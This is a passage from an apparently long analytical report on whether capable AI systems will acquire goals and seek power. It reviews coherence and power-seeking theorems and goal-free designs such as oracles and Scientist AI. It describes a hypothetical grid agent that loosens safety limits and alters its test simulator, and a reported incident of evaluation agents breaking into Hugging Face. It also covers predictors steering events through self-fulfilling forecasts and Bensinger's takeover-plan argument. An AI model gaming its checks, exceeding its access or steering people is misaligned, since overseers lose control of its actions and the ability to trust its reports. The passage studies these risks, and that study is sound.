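Even if long tasks don't strictly require a lasting goal, the process that creates a system might tend to give it one. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They ask why natural selection, which rewards results however an organism gets them, has so often produced creatures that behave as if they want things.

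They begin with a rock, which rolls downhill until something stops it. If it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, they would start to call its behaviour "wantlike". A thermostat comes a little closer to wantlike behaviour. Theirs turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. It needs only a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes and trips a switch. But it doesn't predict, search or learn, so if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heating stays on.

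The next example is the digger wasp, which drags a cricket to the entrance of her burrow, inspects the burrow, and then comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported repeating this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, however, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. Finally, a beaver may be able to treat a leak in its dam as something to stop by any means that works. If the first twigs it finds are rotten, it can learn to look for a different kind.

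Yudkowsky and Soares think that each step from fixed recipes towards flexible planning is useful, because a flexible strategy works against more obstacles. For example, a driver who knows the map can work out new routes that someone who memorises lists of turns would have to learn one by one. They argue that even small amounts of planning must have been useful to animals, because otherwise mice wouldn't have kept brains that are so much bigger than those of spiders and use so much more energy. They expect the same pressure to make AI systems act more as if they want things as the systems become more capable.

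The animal evidence is weaker than the story suggests, as Yudkowsky and Soares partly admit. They say that the cleverer wasps may only have had slightly less rigid reflexes, that a large mental gap between two colonies of one species would be strange, and that their account of the beaver is speculation. The examples illustrate the idea but don't test it. Still, the general claim that flexibility is useful is hard to doubt.

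However, flexibility and lasting goals came together in animals for a reason that may not apply to AI. Nobody gives a beaver instructions, so a beaver that planned very well but had no desires of its own would starve. An AI assistant does get instructions, and if its developers reward it for carrying out what thousands of different users ask, training pushes it to flexibly pursue whatever the current user wants. It might also acquire lasting goals, perhaps in the way Christiano fears, but the usefulness of flexibility doesn't show that it will.

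*The Road to Wanting* points out that a system need not share the goals of whatever produced it. The engineers behind Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, wanted fame, promotion and scientific progress, but Deep Blue searched through chess moves and did not want its engineers to become famous.

### Whether computers can want

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow objects to describing AI as having desires or goals. In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he thinks of any computer as a Turing machine, a device without desires that follows simple instructions as it reads input, uses memory and produces output. Its behaviour can be immensely complicated, and Rice's theorem implies that no general method can determine from any program's code what its output will be like. But Fortnow says we shouldn't treat our failure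 to understand an algorithm as evidence that it is an agent. If AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes that to its training. He worries more about people who misuse AI or trust it too much.

Readers asked Fortnow whether human brains do something other than computation. If they don't, computation can produce at least the strong appearance of desires. Another reader suggested that following instructions at a low level might be agency when described at a higher level. For example, someone could accept that neurons follow the laws of chemistry and still correctly predict that a hungry man will look for food.

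Fortnow's objection misses Soares's argument, because Soares makes no claim about feelings or inner states. Fortnow accepts that training may produce goal-oriented behaviour in AI. If that behaviour included getting around every attempt to switch the system off, it would be just as dangerous whether or not "want" was the right word for it. The theorem he mentions also offers little reassurance, since no general method can show that programs will never behave this way either, although people can sometimes prove it for a particular program designed for the purpose.

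Fortnow's stronger objection is that talk of agents replaces mechanism with metaphor. Once we describe a system as wanting something, we can easily assume that it will behave like a person who wants that thing, even in situations where nobody has observed it. That assumption fails badly for the chess engine, which "wants" to win but doesn't care if someone overturns the board.

### Danger in the plan itself

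Rob Bensinger also thinks people pay too much attention to agents, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Fortnow's. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay MIRI published in April 2023, he argues that the danger lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world towards some state that is very hard to reach. He counts thoughts and pieces of text as actions.

Bensinger imagines picking a plan at random from all the plans that anyone could write down, weighted by length, which his readers took to mean favouring shorter plans. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation, software that reproduces the workings of a human brain. Bensinger thinks that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. He argues that a project that difficult usually requires knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous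 things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering as many resources as possible and eliminating potential threats, and humans are both a resource and a potential threat.

No one in this scenario wants power. An earlier essay, *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, makes the same point about a list of the most common successful plans, where no agent chooses among the plans or acts on them.

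If Bensinger is right, a system with no goals of its own might still produce plans that involve acquiring resources and removing people who are in the way, because those are good methods of achieving what the user asked for. A well-meaning doctor who asked for a cure for cancer and faithfully carried out the instructions could cause the disaster that the standard argument blames on an AI's own goals. Even a complete refutation of step 2 would then leave most of the danger in place.

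The natural response is to read the plan before carrying it out, a suggestion that *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* attributes to an imaginary researcher who is thoughtful but a bit too optimistic. Soares's biology example shows why this is harder than it sounds, since a complete plan may be too long to read and a plan that arrives one step at a time may not reveal what it will lead to. The lack of a goal does help, because the system has no reason to disguise a dangerous step, as a system with its own goal might. People reading the plan are therefore looking for accidents rather than deception.

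Bensinger's random plan also drew several criticisms in the LessWrong discussion of *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. The researcher Quintin Pope, replying to an earlier version Bensinger had posted on Twitter, objected that training a neural network is nothing like drawing at random from everything that would score well. He added that human plans don't look like random plans either, which is evidence against such processes tending to produce them. Bensinger acknowledges in a footnote that a random plan isn't a particularly good model of what AI systems produce, but he thinks it is a better one, in the ways that matter, than the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans.

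One commenter proposed a more careful version, in which human plans have unusual features that come from human biology and culture, and the plans of large neural networks will lack them. Another replied that language models learn from human writing and so pick up much of how humans think. This is partly an empirical question. The amount of human writing in a model's training is a reason to expect its plans to be less alien than random ones, but a weaker reason for plans that go far beyond anything a human has written.

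There is also a problem with the counting. One reader didn't see why lethal plans should be the most common kind among plans that succeed. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight, and adding a world takeover takes fifty more digits. The longer plan then has about a quadrillionth of the original's weight. Takeover plans can still dominate if there are enormously many of them, or if direct plans nearly always fail. Bensinger seems to mean the latter, because he is talking about extremely hard goals. But then the argument depends on how hard a goal has to be before direct plans stop working, and he doesn't say whether, for example, developing a new cancer drug is hard enough.

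Richard Ngo, another researcher who worries about AI risk, also criticised the Twitter version, which differed from the published essay in many ways. He called it a terrible way to explain the basics. He worries about agents that try to achieve goals, and he objected to Bensinger's calling that a misconception. A commenter on LessWrong partly agreed with Ngo but defended the emphasis on plans, arguing that instrumental convergence is a property of problems rather than of agents and that newcomers are often confused about this. That may be right about the problems, but a system still has to choose the plan. A system that looks for the plan with the highest chance of success has reason to favour one that removes every possible threat, while a system that takes the first plan that seems good enough may never consider such a plan. This difference is in the system rather than the problem, so even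 on Bensinger's account it matters a good deal how hard the system choosing the plan is trying to succeed.

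## What the theorems on coherence and power-seeking assume

A proof that every capable system must pursue goals would settle the question. Defenders of the standard argument sometimes cite two sets of theorems that seem to come close to such a proof. Coherence theorems are about consistency among preferences, and power-seeking theorems are about how often keeping options open is advantageous. Both assume a system that already has preferences or a reward to maximise, so neither can show that a capable system must have them.

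### What coherence theorems prove

Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny to swap any drink for one they like better. They start with tea. A trader swaps their tea for cocoa, then the cocoa for coffee, then the coffee for tea, charging a penny each time. They now have tea again but are three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump.

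Money pumps support certain rules for preferences, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem shows what follows from the rules. As *There are no coherence theorems* explains, an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. (A utility is a number attached to an outcome, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.) In plain terms, the axioms are:

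- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third thing.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

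The book *Money-Pump Arguments* finds compelling money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence. But *There are no coherence theorems* denies that any of the theorems usually cited for the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy establishes it. (A strategy is dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better.) The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for instance, doesn't mention exploitation. One reader replied that adding money pumps to the existing results gives a coherence theorem.

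Completeness is probably the weakest point in that reply. Someone who can't rank a week in Rome against a week in Oslo might swap a Rome ticket and £50 for an Oslo ticket, and then swap the Oslo ticket for a Rome ticket alone, because neither side of each trade seems better. They would have lost £50. But they could have avoided the loss by refusing anything worse than what they had already given up, without ever deciding between Rome and Oslo. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

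Even if every coherence argument in this dispute succeeded, we would know only how an agent with preferences ought to choose, not whether a capable system must have preferences.

### Any behaviour maximises something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function, as long as the function can rank whole histories and not just states of the world at one moment. For example:

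- A faulty robot twitches left, left, then right.
- Give the history "left, left, right" a utility of 1, and every other history 0.

The robot maximises this function perfectly, and no trader could run a money pump on it, yet nobody would say that it was pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and so doesn't logically require goal-directedness.

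We can explain the tea drinker's choices in the same way. If they enjoy a round of swaps, three pence may be a fair price for the entertainment. We can call them inconsistent only if we assume that they care about which drink they end up with and not about how they got it. That is often a sensible assumption about people, but Shah's point is that the theorem doesn't include it, so we have to add it.

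Shah also illustrates how little the axioms contain by imagining a universe without chance, in which an AI can predict exactly what will happen. If AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous there too. But the axioms about gambles don't apply there, which leaves only transitivity. It would be very strange if we could deduce that an AI will take over the world from the fact that it prefers A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. Shah thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. With ten outcomes there are 45 pairs to compare, and a utility function replaces the 45 answers with ten numbers, which can take any values.

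Shah also describes a system that can accurately predict the future and work out how to change it, but whose actions are unaffected by that knowledge. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but an argument that relies on this depends on what people want from machines, so it is no longer purely mathematical.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but maintains that there is an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021) also argues against him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, though a force can be weak. A year later, Grace wrote that coherence arguments suggest an inconsistent system is under some pressure to modify itself, and that how fast this would happen in a given system is an empirical question. How goal-directed a system has to become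 before it is dangerous is also an empirical question. The pressure also depends on the system having a reason to change, such as noticing that it keeps losing money and minding the loss, and the twitching robot has no such reason.

### Counting the ways to stay switched on

Power-seeking theorems are meant to show that most goals give a system reason to keep its options open. The best known come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*.

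Suppose a system has two possible actions. One shuts it down, which leads to a single end state, Off. The other keeps it running and lets it choose between three end states, A, B and C. Whichever end state it reaches lasts forever. If we draw a random reward for each of the four end states, independently and from the same continuous distribution, ties practically never happen and each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore the best action three times in four. If staying on offered 99 end states, it would be best 99 times in 100.

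Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s*, as Thorstad sets it out, by the formula

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*(*s*) is the total reward from now on if the system acts optimally. The discount rate γ is a number below 1, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much. E is an average over all the rewards the system might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the system can still influence, and the fraction at the front stops the total growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each reward in the small case is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the power of Off is 1/2 and the power of the running state is 3/4, which is the average of the highest of three such numbers.

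The theorems don't require this way of drawing rewards. Suppose the rewards are 4 for Off and 1, 2 and 3 for the other end states, so that the system does best to shut down. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers, of which 6 give the 4 to Off and the other 18 favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first state as favour the second. They prove the same about actions that lead to such states, under some conditions on which states the system can reach by other routes.

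But the three-in-four figure is the probability that staying on would earn the most under a randomly drawn reward, not the probability that a system will stay on. Suppose a program finishes its job and exits. If we draw rewards for the four end states at random, staying on would score higher in about three-quarters of the draws, but the program exits every time because it doesn't consult the rewards. The theorem is still true in this case, but it doesn't help us predict what the program will do.

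In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the system finds the best possible policy. They asked instead whether its decision-making is retargetable, meaning that a change of settings would turn it from one outcome towards another. This condition covers many imperfect planners, including some that nobody would describe as maximising anything. It still doesn't cover the exiting program, unless that program has a setting that makes it aim at something else.

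### Dreamland

Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't support the standard argument even for systems that do maximise a reward. One of his objections replaces the single Off state with Dreamland, a large network of states. The system can move freely between these states but can never leave the network, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

If we put 100 end states in Dreamland and leave the three outside it as they were, random rewards favour Dreamland about 97% of the time (100 in 103). By the reasoning that made shutdown look unattractive, most AI systems should now go to Dreamland and count sheep. Thorstad says defenders can either accept this, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or answer that a sophisticated system would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. The second answer is surely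 correct, but it means that we can't learn much about a system's behaviour by counting states.

Which differences between states count depends on what the system cares about, and the theorem was supposed to work without that information. This is a difficulty for the seemingly reasonable defense that the futures open to a running superintelligence really differ from one another, whereas the states in Dreamland differ only on paper.

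Thorstad also questions what the shuffling shows. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to shuffle the four values give a crime the highest value. Listing more crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how he came to have his values, and the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include learning or training.

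This is a strong objection to the counting argument, but Thorstad's case also depends on AI training being more like a decent upbringing than a shuffle. He thinks a superintelligence trained on imperfect data would still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Defenders of step 3 deny this, and the theorems don't resolve the disagreement.

Thorstad also objects to the theorems' use of the word "power", which they define as being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A system would seek power in this sense whether its goal was to save the whales or to benefit humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best policies for a patient system tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they don't prove it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce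 a system's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

### Random agents

Tarsney proves related results in a more general setting, without assuming that the agent collects a stream of rewards. His agent maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any pattern of utilities. It must also give zero probability to uniform functions, which value every outcome equally. Tarsney explains that a system with a uniform function has, in effect, no final goals and doesn't seem to count as an agent. His assumptions therefore exclude this kind of goal-free system. That is reasonable in a paper about agents, but it means that we can't use his results to show that a capable system will be an agent.

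He treats power as the range of gambles over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every gamble that another does, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position also lets the agent adjust each of the old gambles by shifting a little probability from any outcome to any other, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do. An agent that valued all outcomes equally would have no preference for surviving. If it tossed a coin each time someone offered it an off switch, it would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of still running after ten offers.

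Tarsney's results assume that agents maximise expected utility. He calls this a substantive assumption, and he doubts the argument that optimisation will eliminate every agent that doesn't conform to it. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose.

An example with four outcomes illustrates his proof. In one position, Veto, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In another, Boost, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. An agent that finds three outcomes perfect and one terrible prefers Veto, which guarantees a perfect outcome, to Boost, which gives it a chance of only 5/6. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers Boost, which gives that outcome a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We can't say which position random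 agents tend to choose unless we know how common each type is.

Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive if an AI has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nearly every agent that maximises expected utility would find this tempting, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. The results may be uninformative in a world with many powerful parties, where nobody can hope for anything like absolute power. One party's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily go along with anyone's suggestion, they all have absolute power over the toppings in this sense.

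### When maximising leads to catastrophe

The most alarming of these results is also the most explicit about its conditions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their main theorem requires roughly the following:

- The agent maximises one objective, fixed in advance, that scores outcomes and not the actions that lead to them.
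- It knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest expected score.
- The true value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, or about which outcomes are attainable.
- Any particular outcome is unlikely to be attainable, even for an agent that tries to bring it about.

They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold, which lies between the value of deploying an untrained system and the much lower value of having a superintelligence maximise an arbitrary objective. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

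The amount of information that a safe objective needs is then at least

(1 / *p*) × *D* bits,

where *p* is the highest chance that any single outcome is attainable. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies from the value of maximising an arbitrary objective. The reason for dividing by *p* is that identifying one safe outcome isn't enough if the agent can't reach it. If each outcome has one chance in a thousand of being attainable, the agent needs a list of about a thousand safe ones before it can expect to find one that it can bring about.

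Whether the total is too large to be practical depends heavily on the numbers. With a threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for maximising an arbitrary objective and a *p* of one in a billion, *D* is about 2.3 bits and the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. Developers already use far more data than that in training. Marklund and colleagues get much larger totals by supposing that a single safe outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list needs millions or billions of such outcomes.

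The third condition is also hard to accept as stated, because someone who learns that people dislike one blackout can guess that they will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes, within which the agent can generalise perfectly, and argue that a cluster may be no easier to attain than a single outcome. This may hold for narrow clusters, but a broad one, such as "the power grid works as usual", would be easy to attain, which would make the bound small.

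Their example of what could go wrong is more persuasive than the arithmetic. A coding agent that runs a power grid has an objective based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Loosening the limits and changing the simulator both require skill, but the agent could do them without malice.

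Under the theorem's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from pursuing a fixed objective with great competence. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make it more useful than an untrained one, even when its objective contains very little information. But developers often train a system by reinforcement learning, stop early, and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. Such a system isn't explicitly maximising its training objective while people use it. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which is important for this report, and leave it to future work to establish when frozen systems are safe.

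### Acting on a goal, and how fully

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, finds the same condition in the informal version of the argument, where instrumental convergence applies only to systems that act on final goals, not to systems that merely reason about them. He complains that many discussions drop this condition and treat the thesis as true of anything sufficiently intelligent. He accepts that people could build systems that act on final goals, and that some kinds of selection might produce them by accident, but he argues that someone has to show separately that a system acts on such goals.

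There is some dispute about whether even a system that has goals has a reason to keep them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that keeping one's present goals doesn't belong on Bostrom's list of convergent means, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Häggström would presumably reply that his paperclip AI compares its options before switching goals, while it still wants paperclips.

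Grace argues that a system inclined towards some outcome need not pursue everything that would help to bring it about. A perfect utility maximiser would, but a machine can make an outcome more likely in a wide range of circumstances and still leave many effective ways of achieving it unused. Every real machine does this to some extent, since nobody could carry out the computations that perfect maximisation requires. She calls such machines pseudo-agents, and uses "weak pseudo-agents" for those that are even less like maximisers than people are.

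In one of her examples, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but they are enemies if each will use all the energy in the universe to make sure they get what they want. In another, an AI behaves like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It makes strategic plans and forecasts the market, but it doesn't invent nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that isn't part of the pattern of behaviour its designers gave it. This AI has a goal, but we couldn't use a theorem about maximisers to predict what it will do.

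Grace also doubts that companies will want AI that is as close to a maximiser as possible. They want goal-directed AI because it saves them working out each step themselves. But if a maximiser does damage whenever its goal is slightly wrong, its owners will suffer some of that damage, and they may prefer a system that achieves most of what they want with fewer surprises. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. Grace expects companies to build AI with more agency than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm, but still not a very high degree of agency.

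### Whether training supplies the missing condition

Defenders can accept nearly all of this and answer that training will produce the kind of system the theorems describe. One participant in a discussion of Shah's argument divided the case for danger into the claims that outcomes matter to the system and that a very competent system to which outcomes matter will seek power. The theorems at best support the second claim. But companies increasingly use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, which rewards systems for getting results. The participant thought this was a perfectly good reason to believe that outcomes will matter to these systems.

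Another defender thought that Shah had missed the point of the money pump. In almost any training environment that grades later outcomes, strategies that run in circles score badly, and training removes them. A system that valued circular trades for their own sake could be coherent, but training would remove it too. As an example, the defender cited the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision could not have done that.

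This answers the twitching robot example well, since no company would train or keep such a robot. The incident gives less support to the rest of the standard argument. METR, which investigated it, concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. They found ways around serious obstacles, but apparently for a task they were already doing, so we can't tell whether they had any aim that would outlast that task.

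Training might also lead a system to take resources that it doesn't even represent. Another participant described how this could happen to a chess program that looks ahead through a tree of possible moves:

1. The program explores so many moves early in the game that the computer runs out of memory.
2. The operating system responds by closing other programs.
3. The chess program now has more memory, searches further and wins more often.
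4. Training reinforces the habit of exploring widely at the start.

The program would have learned to shut down its rivals even though its model of the world doesn't include them. This is a thought experiment, and a programmer could prevent the behavior by limiting the program's memory. But it weakens the reassuring idea that a system will leave alone whatever is outside its model.

Shah has come to agree somewhat more with the defenders. He once doubted that developers could build very capable AI just by scaling up reinforcement learning with neural networks. He later thought this more likely, and therefore thought powerful systems more likely to be goal-directed, though he thought it unclear whether such training makes them so. Drexler is more doubtful, and points out that a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all. He calls the goals that training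 can produce "contingent agency", because they depend on developers' choices.

Whether training rewards a system for caring about the long term depends on what the training grades. If a system's score depends only on whether its code passes a set of tests at the end of a six-hour session, training favours whatever gets the code to pass, which may include persistence, clever workarounds and tampering with the tests. Nothing after the session affects the score, so this training doesn't directly reward the system for caring about next year or for staying switched on until then. A company that grades its systems on a year's profits does reward them for caring about the year ahead and for staying switched on through it.

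## Designs meant to give capability without goals

The theorems do not rule out a capable system without goals, and building one would be the most direct way to show that it is possible. A detailed design is weaker evidence, but it can show where a goal would have to come from and what might keep it out. The best-known designs are oracles, Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", and Eric Drexler's scheme for dividing large projects among many AI systems.

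### Oracles

An oracle answers questions but can't take other actions, such as sending emails or moving money. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that people act on the answers. An oracle that had a goal could therefore pursue it by giving whichever answers would lead people to bring it about.

Even a reward for accuracy could give an oracle a goal. An oracle trained to make its forecasts as accurate as possible over many years could improve them by understanding the world better, but also by making the world easier to predict. One that forecasts wheat harvests, for instance, would score well if its advice led every farmer to plant the same reliable variety.

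Earlier research on oracles mostly looked for ways to contain a superintelligence that already existed, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a 2026 paper by Bengio and others. Containment might be useful, but a contained system can still have goals. The paper's approach is to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

Today's chatbots also answer questions, but their training can give them goals in two ways. They learn from text written by people, who have goals, and a model that is good at continuing a person's text may also reproduce that person's scheming. Developers then reward the model for answers that human raters like, which favours answers chosen for their effect on the rater. Scientist AI is an attempt to avoid both problems.

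### Scientist AI

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model uses observations to produce theories about what causes what, each with a probability. An inference machine then estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is correct, averaging over the theories instead of relying on the best one. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, and one implies a 30% chance that a drug damages the liver while the other implies no chance, the machine should report 15%, whereas a system that used only the second theory would report zero.

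Bengio and colleagues say that dangerous agency needs three things: intelligence, the ability to act, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can act only by reporting probabilities, and is supposed to lack goal-directedness. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes the two. By this definition, even a program that sorts photographs has a preference if its designers make it weight one category twice as heavily as another. The test is strict, so a system that passed it should not pursue goals either.

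*Safety from Honesty* describes in more detail how to keep goals out. It relies on a careful way of recording the training data to prevent imitation. If a website says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the data records only that the website made this claim in 2025, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Similarly, a story in which a robot begs people not to switch it off would become evidence that somebody wrote such a story. The predictor should learn to explain why people write such stories rather than to imitate the robot.

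The design uses what the paper calls consequence-invariant training to avoid rewarding the predictor for influencing people. Developers fix the dataset in advance, and training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts turn out best. Developers may record what happens after release, but only as ordinary data for training a later version. The predictor also has no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

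The predictor can still reason about goals. It can estimate how a thief would break into a bank or which lie a fraudster would tell next. It can also forecast the effects of its own answers.

### How unlikely is a dangerous accident?

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by chance. The main theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* limits the probability of this:

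P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion.

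The proof is short once we assume that *C* exists, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit together. In its example, the predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's messages, and the harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors in a group make any given one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

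The paper offers this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. But the figure does, and that is nearly the whole reason it is so small. One blind spot could cause all 10,000 mistakes, for example if a predictor recognised sudden harm to a user but not harm that built up over months. If one predictor in a million had that blind spot, *R* would be at least one in a million. That might still be acceptable, but it is vastly larger than 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

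The argument that *C* is small seems stronger, since training that ignores consequences does not directly select for harmful predictors. It could still favour them by accident if whatever makes a predictor easy to train also tends to give it the blind spot. The paper acknowledges this possibility and says that neither number can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't show that it is small.

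Bengio and colleagues gave a different argument against hidden goals in 2025. Their world model gives shorter theories higher starting probabilities, with each extra binary digit halving the probability. Ten digits of instructions for a hidden agent would make a theory 1,024 times less likely before any evidence came in. However, this argument applies only to the theories, and a goal could instead be in the neural network that estimates the probabilities. For that case, they argue that the network has limited computing power, so using any of it for a secret plan would make the predictions worse. This is plausible for elaborate plans, but less so for a slight and consistent bias, which might need very little computing power.

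### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A predictor may be able to affect what happens by choosing between accurate forecasts. Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the published chance of a bank run is below 50%, making the real chance 5%. At 50% or more, they rush to withdraw their money, making the real chance 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate. The evidence doesn't determine which to publish, and the choice may decide whether the bank survives.

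In general, a forecast *q* is consistent with its own effects if

*q* = P(event | the system publishes *q*).

The bank example has two forecasts that would be accurate once published, but other cases may have none. If people get vaccinated only when the published chance of a flu epidemic is at least 50%, and vaccination cuts the real chance from 80% to 10%, then any published forecast will be wrong.

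A predictor that can choose among several self-fulfilling forecasts could use those choices to steer events. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives the example of a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor forecasts a chance between 25% and 75% that the number will go up, that forecast becomes the actual chance. The predictor could say 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10. Starting from zero, the number would reach 10 after about 20 steps on average and then stay near it. The predictor would be pursuing a goal even though all its forecasts were perfectly accurate.

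A formal version of consequence-invariance rules out steering towards 10. The setup is unchanged if we swap up with down and positive numbers with negative ones, and the condition requires the predictor to respect that symmetry. If it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down equally hard at −3, whereas steering towards 10 would require pushing up in both places. But a predictor that steered towards zero would satisfy the condition, as the paper notes. The protection the condition gives in the real world depends on how many such symmetries there are, which the paper doesn't analyse.

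The same example shows why the ban on selecting predictors by their later success matters. If the forecast is always 50%, nobody can guess the next step better than chance, but if it is always 75% or 25%, the likelier result happens three times in four. A company that kept whichever version had predicted best after release would therefore favour versions that push the number hard, even if nobody asked for that.

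Two proposals deal with forecasts that affect themselves. In the 2026 design, ordinary code outside the predictor chooses between consistent forecasts, using a rule that people have written and can check. For the bank, the rule might be to publish the consistent forecast that leads to less harm. The 2025 paper suggests asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. That works well for the flu, because the answer is 80% and the warning makes people get vaccinated. It could work badly for a shaky bank if the chance of a run would be 60% without any forecast and publishing that figure raises it to 90%. The predictor would then have a large impact without aiming at it, so Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to check whether releasing an answer would do harm.

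### One task with two boundaries

A predictor that only returns probabilities doesn't do much by itself. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses Scientist AI as a supervisor for other systems and gives the example of a scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch. We can extend this example to see what happens when a scaffold repeatedly calls a goal-free predictor.

Suppose a hospital's booking website has a security hole, and someone writes a scaffold to close it. The scaffold does the following:

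1. It generates several possible patches.
2. It asks the predictor how likely each one is to close the hole within an hour.
3. It installs the patch with the highest probability.
4. It checks the website. If the hole is still open, it adds what happened to the record and goes back to step 1.

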